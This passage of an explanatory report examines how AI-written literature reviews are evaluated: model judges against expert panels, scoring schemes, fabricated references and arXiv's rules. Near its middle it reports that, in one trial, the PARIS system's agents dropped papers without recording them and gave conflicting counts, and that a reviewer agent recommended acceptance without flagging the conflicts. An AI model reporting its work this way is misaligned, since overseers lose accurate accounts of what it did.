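For general questions, such as how a field developed or what its main algorithms are, a model judge compares two answers to the same question. The results are win rates, apparently against the human review. OpenAI's Deep Research won more than half of its comparisons on six of the seven types of general question, including 77.5% on history.

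Other questions concern details of the topic, such as how the organisation of tiles and pixels in a 3D graphics method relates to the way a graphics processor divides its work. On these questions, Deep Research scored only 1.97 out of 10. AutoSurvey scored 1.58, SurveyForge 1.48 and LLM×MapReduce-V2 3.19.

The detailed questions come from paragraphs of human-written reviews, and the human review scores 10 by definition. A machine-written review could explain other details equally well and get no credit for them. LLM×MapReduce-V2 also wrote by far the longest reviews, which gave it more chances to include an answer. The low scores show that the systems omit much of the detail human authors chose to include, but the human reviews aren't necessarily five times as informative.

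The quiz also changes which system looks best. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang and colleagues found that Deep Research scored higher than LLM×MapReduce-V2 on content (4.42 against 4.20) but did worse on the detailed questions. They recommend looking at both results, since a review can cover a subject without answering a reader's questions.

### Experts choose between two drafts

The most informative expert test is LitReview Arena, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They took topics from literature reviews on AI published between 2022 and 2025, each with more than 50 citations. They recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew.

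Each expert saw two anonymous drafts side by side, in random order, and could follow citations or search for other papers. The experts answered five questions about which draft covered the literature more completely, supported its claims better, organised earlier work more clearly, suggested better directions for research, and would be more useful as a starting point. For each question, they could choose either draft, call a tie or reject both. They were warned against rewarding fluent prose, a long reference list or generic remarks about future work.

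The experts made about 3,000 judgements, each with answers to all five questions. In 904 matches between a human draft and a machine draft, the experts picked a winner on overall usefulness. The machine draft won 208 of them, or 23.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated ratings like those of chess players, in which only the gap between two ratings matters:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

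On overall usefulness, the human drafts had a rating of 1,668.8 and GPT-5.2, the best system, had 1,449.1. With a gap of 219.7 points, GPT-5.2's chance of beating a human draft is 1 / (1 + 10^(219.7 / 400)), or about 22%.

The same formula gives its chances on the other questions:

| Question | GPT-5.2's gap to human drafts | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | 29 points | 46% |
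| Literature coverage | 155 points | 29% |
| Structure | 180 points | 26% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 points | 22% |
| Research suggestions | 249 points | 19% |

Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research made better research suggestions than GPT-5.2, but was still 199 points behind the human drafts.

The 22% for GPT-5.2 is probably inconsistent with the 23.0% for all systems together. Based on the ratings, every other system has a much lower chance of beating a human draft, such as 10% for Sonar Deep Research and 1% for OpenAI's Deep Research. If all nine systems had faced human drafts equally often, the ratings would imply a combined win rate of only about 5%. Either GPT-5.2 played most of those matches or the ratings exaggerate the gaps between systems. The 23.0%, which is based on a count of wins, is the safer figure.

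The human drafts may also have been better than the average published review, since they may have come from the highly cited reviews that supplied the topics. Some experts may have recognised a well-known review in their own field, even without the authors' names.

### What the experts valued and where they disagreed

Zhao and colleagues conclude that structure and research suggestions matter most to experts, because their ratings correlate most closely with overall usefulness (0.99 and 0.96, against 0.90 for coverage). This evidence is weak because there were only ten contestants, counting the human drafts as one, and claim support also has a correlation of 0.96 in the published ratings. Experts who liked a draft may simply have rated it higher on every question.

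In one match on measuring the performance of medical image analysis, an expert found one draft better organised but preferred the other overall. The preferred draft covered more and connected the choice of measure to risks for patients.

Systems built for literature reviews had a different pattern of weaknesses. Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, was 12 points behind the human drafts on structure, which implies a 48% chance of beating one. SurveyForge was 38 points behind. Both did worst on coverage and claim support, where they trailed by 134 to 181 points. Machine-written reviews therefore need not be poorly structured, although these ratings are less certain because they cover only a subset of the topics.

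The results of a small biology trial were more like GPT-5.2's. On average, agentic systems scored 536 points below human drafts on structure and 485 below on research suggestions, but only 130 below on claim support.

Two experts judging the same draft gave the same verdict on overall usefulness 86% of the time and on coverage 83%, but only 64% on structure, 56% on claim support and 56% on research suggestions. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 36, so the figures may come from just 36 comparisons.

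Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, which makes gaps look smaller. The 29-point gap on claim support may therefore be small partly because experts found it hard to tell which draft had better support. Judging support properly means reading the cited papers. The gap on research suggestions was large despite equally poor agreement, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A model judge reverses the result

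Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the matches to a model judge, Qwen3-235B, with the same five questions. On overall usefulness, its ratings were very different from the experts':

| Contestant | Experts' rating | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 | 1,370 |
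| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first, while the model judge ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality. Another model judge, DeepSeek V3.2, agreed with the first about 75% of the time. The two probably share preferences, so agreement between model judges is poor evidence that either is right.

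The judge did much better at comparing machines. Without the human drafts, its ranking matches the experts' except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, and the correlation is 0.97. With the human drafts, the ratings in the table give a correlation of 0.64. Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they compared rankings from the 500 matches only. In either case, most of the disagreement concerns the human drafts.

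### Teaching the judge what experts prefer

To improve the judge, Zhao and colleagues showed it examples of expert decisions before each match. Their calibrated judge, LitJudge, receives up to three earlier matches between drafts with a similar structure, three on similar topics, and three research gaps from human-written drafts. This raised the correlation with the experts' ranking from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 on research suggestions, but barely changed it on coverage.

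The method also worked with other judges, though by very different amounts:

| Judge | Without examples | With LitJudge's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples did slightly better than Qwen with examples, so the choice of judge matters as much as the calibration. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's correlation to 0.634, a gain about half as large as LitJudge's.

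Part of the gain may come simply from the judge learning to favor human drafts. In the ratings above, moving only the human drafts, from eighth place to first, would raise the correlation from 0.64 to 0.98. Human drafts win most of their matches in the examples, and all the sample research gaps come from human drafts. A calibrated judge could therefore match the experts' ranking without judging reviews by the qualities the experts valued. It might also underrate a machine-written review that was better than the human drafts. Zhao and colleagues recommend using LitJudge for development and initial screening, not as a replacement for expert review.

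A judge can also rank systems correctly and still be wrong about a particular review, because errors on individual reviews can cancel out in an average. The uncalibrated Qwen judge matched 61% of the experts' verdicts on overall usefulness, with half credit whenever the expert had no preference. That level of agreement may be enough for a developer comparing two systems on hundreds of topics, but not for a reader with one review.

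### Why other studies trust model judges

Several studies report that model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 machine-written reviews, and their average agreement with the model judges was above 0.80. When Yang and colleagues evaluated DeepSurvey, their judge also agreed with individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

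*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a similar test, using only ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas correlated at 0.59 with experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts.

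These studies mostly ask judges to compare one machine's work with another's, a task the Qwen judge in LitReview Arena also did well. Judges have more trouble when human work is among the options. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that model judges overrated the novelty of machine-written research questions and tended to break ties in favour of the machine-written ones. Two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but agreement between experts and model judges was as low as 22%.

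An automated judge can rank systems badly even when it compares only machine-written reviews, as the −0.13 in *SurveyLens* shows, though that judge was a small model giving a general impression. A strong judge with detailed criteria is probably good enough to compare review systems with one another, but its scores are much less trustworthy as evidence that a system has matched or overtaken human authors.

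### WeaveEval and the price of a better score

The most detailed recent scoring scheme is WeaveEval, which Zhang and colleagues built to test SurveyWeave. It has 14 measures in five groups: evidence, coverage, synthesis, new insight and presentation. The overall score, out of 100, is the average of the five group scores. For coverage and part of synthesis, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote checklists based on one to five human-written reviews of each topic. A system can therefore get credit for explaining an important idea without matching the structure or references of any one review.

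Zhang and colleagues also scored the reviews with DAS-Eval, a scheme from the developers of Deep Academic Survey that uses a different judge. The table gives both scores for the six systems they ran themselves, with the average cost and time per review:

| System | WeaveEval, of 100 | DAS-Eval, of 5 | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 87.5 | 4.58 | $27.82 | 113 |
| SurveyForge | 81.3 | 4.05 | $7.60 | 13 |
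| TargetedRAG | 81.1 | 4.51 | $0.40 | 12 |
| Codex | 79.9 | 4.51 | $1.05 | 26 |
| AutoSurvey | 77.8 | 4.10 | $4.39 | 16 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 74.4 | 4.04 | $7.72 | 79 |

SurveyWeave came first under both schemes, but the size of its lead differed greatly between them. It beat TargetedRAG on all 36 topics in WeaveEval, but in DAS-Eval it won on 15, tied on seven and lost on 14. SurveyForge ranked second in one scheme and fifth in the other.

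The WeaveEval scores are repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge score six reviews again, the total changed by 0.8 points on average and 2.5 at most. But the scores could still be consistently biased, because GPT-6.1 Sol both wrote the reviews and gave many of the marks. SurveyWeave could benefit most from such a bias because its agents also use the model to revise their text.

TargetedRAG's result may be the most interesting for someone who wants a quick introduction to a topic. It scored only 6.4 points below SurveyWeave and cost 40 cents, though that presumably excludes the cost of finding the papers, which came from SurveyWeave's collection.

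Zhang and colleagues also asked three co-authors how useful SurveyWeave's reviews would be to a researcher new to the topic. The raters knew which system had written the reviews and saw no human-written ones for comparison. They completed 25 of their 45 assigned ratings. The average was 4.28 out of 5, with 88% of the ratings at 4 or 5 and none below 3.

Those figures imply ten ratings of 5, twelve of 4 and three of 3. On the raters' scale, a 4 meant that the review was accurate and well organised but mostly summarised papers "without much insight". Only a 5 required insight beyond summary, and even friendly readers gave it to fewer than half of the reviews.

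### Expert tests of newer models

LitReview Arena tested models from late 2025 and earlier. Expert tests of newer models are much smaller and don't include blind comparisons with human reviews. SurveyWeave's raters saw only reviews that SurveyWeave wrote. The two experts in the study by Al Kalbani and colleagues rated newer tools, but all three texts they read were machine-written.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists preferred summaries written by their colleagues to those written by models, but the models were old and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The specialists also correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a summary 64% of the time, so knowing or suspecting who wrote it could have influenced some of their choices.

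The 23.0% win rate may be out of date. GPT-5.2 was 220 points behind the human drafts, but it was 314 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, another model from late 2025. If two models from the same period can differ by that much, a year of progress could plausibly have closed the smaller gap to human authors. A model judge can't settle whether it has, because such judges have been least reliable when comparing human and machine writing.

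## What a reader can check, and what authors and publishers should disclose

Win rates and judges' scores describe how a system performs on average, so someone reading a single machine-written review still has to check it. Looking up the references and comparing sentences with the cited papers is slow but possible. Omissions are harder to check because the reference list contains only the papers that the system found and kept. If a review of software that detects machine-written text cites nothing on reworded text, the reader can't tell from the review whether nobody has studied the question, the search missed the studies, a publisher's website blocked the program, or the model rejected the papers after reading their abstracts.

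In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, four researchers gave Claude 31 papers on food systems to review, and the text it wrote left out 11 of them. The review read well and gave no sign of the gap, a problem the paper calls the "bias of ignorance". The researchers could detect the omissions because they had the list of supplied papers, which an ordinary reader doesn't have.

### Records that would expose an omission

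| Record | Failures it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact queries, databases and dates | Narrow search terms, unread pages of results, a database that ends too early |
| Access conditions, including logins and blocked websites | Papers the program could not open or knew only from abstracts |
| Every paper found, with the decision on it and the reason | Relevant papers that the model rejected, or accepted and then never cited |
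| A table linking each claim to a passage in its source | Real references that don't support the sentence |
| Model versions, prompts and settings | Results that depend on an old model or on the wording of a request |

The list of papers the system found is probably the most useful disclosure. A reader can pick five papers that clearly belong in the review and look for them in the list. If one is absent, the search missed it. If it is marked as rejected, screening wrongly excluded it. If it is marked as accepted but the review doesn't cite it, the system dropped it after screening. This test works only for papers the reader already knows, so it can't reveal every omission.

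Such lists can be incomplete. Gemini named only 16 of the 35 articles it reported on the Spanish plume. Al Kalbani and colleagues want future evaluations to require a complete list from every tool. They also advise researchers to search with their library's subscriptions and to find out where and why websites blocked the tool.

Reasons for rejection are useful because competent people disagree about relevance. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, two of the researchers independently rated 280 papers on a three-point scale. The paper measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

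kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two researchers scored only 0.31 with each other. One of them scored 0.17 with Claude, and the other scored −0.01 with ChatGPT. With so little agreement, a reader can tell little from a bare list of accepted papers about whether they would have chosen the same ones.

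A table of claims and passages needs to quote enough of each source to show the context. One of Claude's reviews reported that nature conservation brings in less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, and used this to question whether markets can make farming sustainable. The figures were correct, but the original paper gave them in a discussion of how essential subsidies had been, so a table that quoted only the two percentages would make the review's sentence look well supported.

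### Whether a search can be repeated

Readers can't rely on repeating a search to find out what it missed, because a second run may return different papers. Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested this with four widely available AI tools in sixteen runs. Some runs used a request in ordinary language, and others ran a Boolean query (keywords joined by words such as AND and OR) on Scopus, a large index of journal articles. They recorded up to 20 references per run, checked their identifiers and details, and compared them with a librarian's list from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

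Requests in ordinary language often returned too few papers, included references with faulty identifiers or details, and overlapped little with the librarian's list. With Boolean queries, more runs finished and more of the references could be checked, but the results still changed when a query was repeated. If the sixteen runs were spread evenly over the tools and the two kinds of request, each combination had only two runs, which is enough to show that results change but not to estimate how much they usually change.

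Leon and Kudelka conclude that a set of references can be unstable even when every reference in it is correct. For example, two runs might each return 20 real and relevant papers, with 12 in common:

overlap = 12 / (20 + 20 − 12) = 43%

All 28 papers would pass a citation check, but reviews written from the two runs would draw on noticeably different evidence.

*Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports that Boolean searches written by models often give inconsistent results. The inconsistency probably comes from the models, which may write a different query each time. A fixed query should return the same records whenever it runs on an unchanged database, so authors can largely avoid the problem by publishing the query as well as the prompt that produced it.

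This is less helpful for tools that don't search by keyword. Tay, who writes about academic search tools, points out that repeatability depends on the search mechanism. A deep research agent also chooses new queries as it reads, so a log of what it searched and opened may be the only way to follow its work.

### Checking the collection before writing

PARIS, a system for systematic reviews built by Cruz and colleagues, keeps a log of its work. A coordinating agent in Claude Code directs 15 specialised agents, and each saves its output as a file. The files should contain every query and the reason for every decision on a paper. The system also stops three times for a human decision, first on borderline papers, then on the whole collection and finally on the outline.

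Before the second stop, PARIS grades the collection from 0 to 100:

QualityScore = 100 × (0.30 × network + 0.25 × bibliometric + 0.20 × semantic + 0.25 × process)

Each part has a score from 0 to 1. The network part measures how clearly the papers fall into groups that share references. The bibliometric part covers citation counts and the spread of years and journals, and the semantic part covers keywords and repetition in the abstracts. The process part covers the share of screened papers that the system kept, the balance of sources and the papers' relevance scores. None of the parts measures recall, so a collection can score well and still lack important studies.

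Cruz and colleagues tried the system on AI chatbots and university students' learning. The first collection had 79 papers and scored 74.6. PARIS reported that only one was from before 2023 and that nine works cited by several of the papers were missing. The researcher chose to improve the collection. After a search for older studies and a check of the papers' references, it had 100 papers, 19 of them from before 2023, and scored 81.9.

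The check clearly helped, because the first collection could have supported almost no account of chatbots before ChatGPT. But the list of gaps was more useful than the grade, which was a poor guide to that problem. PARIS had predicted that searching for the older studies would add only about 0.3 points. Most of the actual gain came from the network part of the grade, which rose partly because the older papers formed small groups of their own. The final grade also depends on how links between papers are defined. It falls from 81.9 to 74.0 if two papers count as linked when they share two references instead of three.

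The second trial, on AI methods for systematic reviews, went worse. The search agent took only the first five or six results of most queries and discarded off-topic papers without recording them. It also saved one-sentence paraphrases instead of the abstracts, and later agents worked from the paraphrases. Different files gave the number of accepted papers as 114, 117, 123 or 125. The manuscript cited only 28 works. An agent acting as reviewer recommended acceptance with minor revisions and did not flag the conflicting counts.

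Cruz and colleagues found these faults by going through the saved files, which made the errors detectable but did not prevent them. PARIS also stopped for human decisions, but in the first trial the researcher told the coordinating agent to decide on all 72 borderline papers itself. A review can therefore report human checkpoints at which no person judged anything. Cruz and colleagues recommend recomputing every number from the underlying data instead of trusting an agent's summary. They have not yet compared PARIS's reviews with independent human ones.

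They also compared PARIS with the 27 items of the PRISMA checklist for systematic reviews and found that it fully supports 8 and partly supports 11. It does best on documenting the search and selection, but it has no step for judging each study's risk of bias or the certainty of the overall evidence. So a reader could have a complete record of how PARIS found a study without knowing whether the study is reliable.

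### Does checking use up the time saved?

Machine-written reviews may be useful as starting points because they quickly give a broad view of a field. *Writing literature reviews with AI* found models most useful for sorting papers, because a rough summary helps a researcher decide which ones to read properly. Cruz and colleagues likewise consider PARIS best suited to mapping a field and writing first drafts.

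The argument against using a model to write a review is that someone has to find and repair its errors. One of the four researchers spent eight hours working the 11 missing papers back into Claude's review, longer than they say it normally takes to draft a review from existing notes. They also describe a paradox. An author needs to know the field to notice what is wrong, but people learn a field by reading the papers that the model was supposed to read for them. This was one team's experience with 2025 models, and newer systems may omit fewer papers, but an author would still need to know the field to notice their errors.

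Whether checking is worth the time depends on the purpose. A SurveyWeave review cites 157 papers on average. At ten minutes each, checking one claim per paper would take about 26 hours, and an author who wants to publish the review should do it. A student who uses it to pick ten papers to read can skip most of this checking, and will find many of the errors about those ten by reading them. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to treat a machine-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify rather than a draft. This makes sense even when the text is accurate, because editing a fluent draft encourages people to polish sentences they haven't checked.

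### A flood of reviews?

Not every author checks generated text, and readers may struggle to find the good reviews among the careless ones. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compares the large number of AI-generated reviews to a denial-of-service attack, in which so many requests reach a website that real visitors can't get through. Its example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, which was the subject of more than five review preprints in about a month.

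A study of computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 found 10,063 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. So did the number of authors who posted more than three such papers in a month with fewer than two collaborators. Software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text also gave higher scores to the papers posted after 2022.

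These measures are weak evidence that machines wrote the reviews. A title search also catches papers about peer review or opinion surveys, and Lin and colleagues don't compare the growth with that of computer science papers in general. The detectors are a bigger problem, because their scores were rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

| Detector | 2020 to 2021 | 2021 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
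|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | +23% | +11% | +31% | +42% |
| MAGE | +16% | +19% | +71% | +53% |

The later increases are larger, which fits growing use of language models. But ChatGPT can't explain the early increases, so something else must also affect the scores. Detectors also have trouble distinguishing a review that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model polished.

Lin and colleagues also compared the reference lists of reviews on similar topics. These overlapped by less than 40% before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards, and they suggest that the authors may have used the same models. But the samples were small, and reviews of a new topic tend to share references because there are few papers to cite. Lin and colleagues attribute the overlap to models repeatedly citing the same prominent papers, which is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the typical machine-written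 review cites too many obscure ones.

There is better evidence of careless use of models in papers of all kinds. Zhao and colleagues, who audited 111 million references, also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. From before 2023 to 2025, the arXiv output of authors who cited fabricated references grew 1.93 times as much as that of comparable authors. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers identified these authors, since someone who posts more papers has more chances to include a fabricated reference.

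The number of reviews is growing, and more authors are writing with language models. No one knows how many of the new reviews are mostly machine-written.

### What arXiv and publishers require

arXiv responded on October 31, 2025. Under the rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), review articles and position papers (which argue for an opinion) in computer science must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before their authors submit them to arXiv. 404 Media reports that arXiv described this as firmer enforcement of old rules more than a change of policy, and that it blamed language models for making papers without new results "fast and easy to write". Ordinary research papers are unaffected, according to The Decoder, though arXiv may extend the rule to other fields that have the same problem.

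The rule can't stop such reviews from circulating elsewhere. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford's computer scientists they could post their reviews there.

arXiv has since added a penalty that covers all fields. Authors who submit unchecked model output risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model asking someone to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

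Neither rule deals with omissions. A review with 150 real references and a badly skewed selection contains no incontrovertible evidence of a problem. Peer reviewers might notice the gap if they know the field, but they don't reliably catch even errors that are easy to look up. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still in the published versions. Most of these papers were not reviews, and the data predate arXiv's new rules, but they suggest that acceptance by a journal is weak assurance that a paper's references are real.

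Publishers such as Elsevier require authors to declare the use of AI in writing and to describe its use in the research in the methods section, according to Cruz and colleagues. In a joint 2025 statement, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews called for transparency, human oversight and evidence that a tool performs adequately before anyone uses it in a review. Under the 2026 ARISMA guidelines, AI should be an "inspected, benchmarked, logged, and reversible assistant rather than an autonomous reviewer".

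The last two are more useful to a reader than a general declaration that the authors used a language model, which doesn't show which databases the model searched or which papers it rejected. But these guidelines are mainly for systematic reviews and mapping studies, where authors already have to document their methods, while most systems that write whole reviews produce narrative ones. Journals could fix much of this by asking for the search log and the list of rejected papers as a supplement to any review that relied on a model to find its sources. This would be little work for authors if the software saves both automatically.

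### Can biased citations feed back into later reviews?

Biased or fabricated citations in reviews could affect later searches and models. The best evidence concerns fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but are already listed in Google Scholar as references in other papers. Someone who looks up such a title there may take the entry as proof that the paper exists.

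The audit itself has this weakness, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. Once enough papers cited a fabricated reference, the audit could stop counting it as fabricated. But repeated titles don't prove that authors copied them from one another, because two people who ask the same model about the same topic could independently receive the same invented reference.

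For real papers, a feedback loop is plausible but unproven. SurveyWeave ranks background papers by how many papers on the topic cite them. If its collection included 40 machine-written reviews that all cited the same famous paper, that paper would gain 40 citations in the ranking without anyone having judged it useful, and might displace a better one. Lin and colleagues fear a related problem, "literature poisoning", in which weak reviews cite one another until they look important, but they offer no data on it. To test for such a loop, researchers would need to follow similar papers over several years and see whether the ones that models recommend gain citations faster.

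Zhao and colleagues warn that future models could also learn today's fabricated references, because developers often train models on the same open collections of papers. They did not test this, and developers could filter out references that match no real publication before training. A preference for famous papers would be much harder to remove, because the references to them are real.
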